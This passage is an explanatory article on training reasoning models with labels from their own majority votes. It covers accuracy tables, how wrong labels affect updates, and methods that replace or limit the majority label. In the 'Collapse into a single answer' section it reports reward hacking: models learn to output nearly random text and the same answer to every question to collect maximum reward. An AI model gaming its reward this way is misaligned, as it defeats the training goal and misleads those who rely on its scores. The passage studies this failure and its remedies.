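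Even so, the method produced large gains in practice. These are the average accuracies of single responses before and after training on each benchmark's own questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

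The gains were smaller on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

### Why wrong labels often do little harm

On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" because most wrong answers differ from the wrong label and so correctly get a reward of 0. But reward accuracy alone doesn't explain how the model learns. The model was right only about 13% of the time, so giving every response a 0 would have been about 87% accurate without teaching it anything.

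Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines many questions and changes weights that they all share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own responses accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority on 76 questions in its first training batch, yet, to a first approximation, the full update made right answers more likely on 82% of them. The table for 202020 therefore shows only the effect of that question's own label, which the rest of the batch can outweigh.

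Wrong labels do lasting harm when they push the model in the same direction on many questions. Suppose a program flips each correct reward $r$, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ disappears when the update subtracts the average, so random flips only make the update smaller. With 30% flipped, the expected update is 40% of its normal size and points the same way. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on a small Qwen model. When they instead flipped the same share of rewards by a fixed rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed the same way.

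Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, training on majority labels and training on known answers produced updates in almost the same average direction. This explains how a model can become more accurate than the vote that supplied its labels, since what it learns on one question can correct its majority answer on another. A vote over 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 before test-time training and 85.2% afterwards. But small differences add up over many updates, and training on known answers still gave better results on new questions. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail on widely held misconceptions, where the errors push the model in the same direction.

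### Collapse into a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training for longer and on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority labels and tested it on separate competition problems. Its accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. When the training questions came from MATH or past AIME papers, this peak matched that of a model trained on known answers.

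On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy with majority labels peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while accuracy with known answers kept improving. The reward from majority labels jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earns the maximum reward, since all the responses to each question match.

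*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how much sugar to dissolve to make a certain solution, the model calculated the right mass, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned full reward. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, this is the extreme case of a shared error, because every question reinforces the same habit.

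Training on a small test set didn't collapse in this way. With only 30 AIME questions, the model soon settled on one answer to nearly every question, but the answers differed between questions. Once all the responses to a question agree, none has an above-average reward, so the model stops learning from that question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this happens before the model can find the shortcut. Stopping also leaves any wrong majority answer in place, and the gain over a majority vote by the original model was fairly small.

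They tried three ways to prevent the collapse on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same point on every test set, so known answers to 1% of the training questions were enough to find it.
- **Fixing the labels.** Labels from the original model's votes kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. A model that answers 0 to everything gains little from such labels, because they don't change to match it.
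- **Using easier questions.** Training on the third of questions where the vote was most united delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. Accuracy was comparable to training on known answers to the full set.

Only the first of these needs known answers, but none of them corrects a wrong label on a question where the original model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

### Replacing the majority label

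Other methods try to improve the labels themselves. *Beyond Majority Voting*, which Wu, Tan and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses the model's own judgement to choose the label. The method groups the responses by final answer, takes one from each group and shortens it to its main steps. The model then compares these summaries and picks the most plausible one. In the multiple-of-30 example, it would compare one solution ending in 202020 with one ending in 2220, so the 29 votes to 19 would no longer decide the label.

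With this method, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's single responses on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8%. This was 9.1 points higher than with majority labels, a difference of less than three of the 30 problems. The label now depends on how well the model judges its own solutions, so own-error dependence can still make the label wrong. In the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, small models that compared their own solutions in a similar way did worse than a plain vote.

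A more cautious approach keeps the majority label but limits how much the model learns from it when the votes are scattered. Wang, Wang and colleagues did this and matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. Their method reduces the influence of labels that might change if the answers were sampled again, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the full range of answers and penalises overconfident responses, so a large majority doesn't automatically get the full reward.

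*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from outside the model by checking responses with tools before the vote sets the label. In the multiple-of-30 example, a short search program could make 2220 the label, and training would then reward the 19 correct responses.
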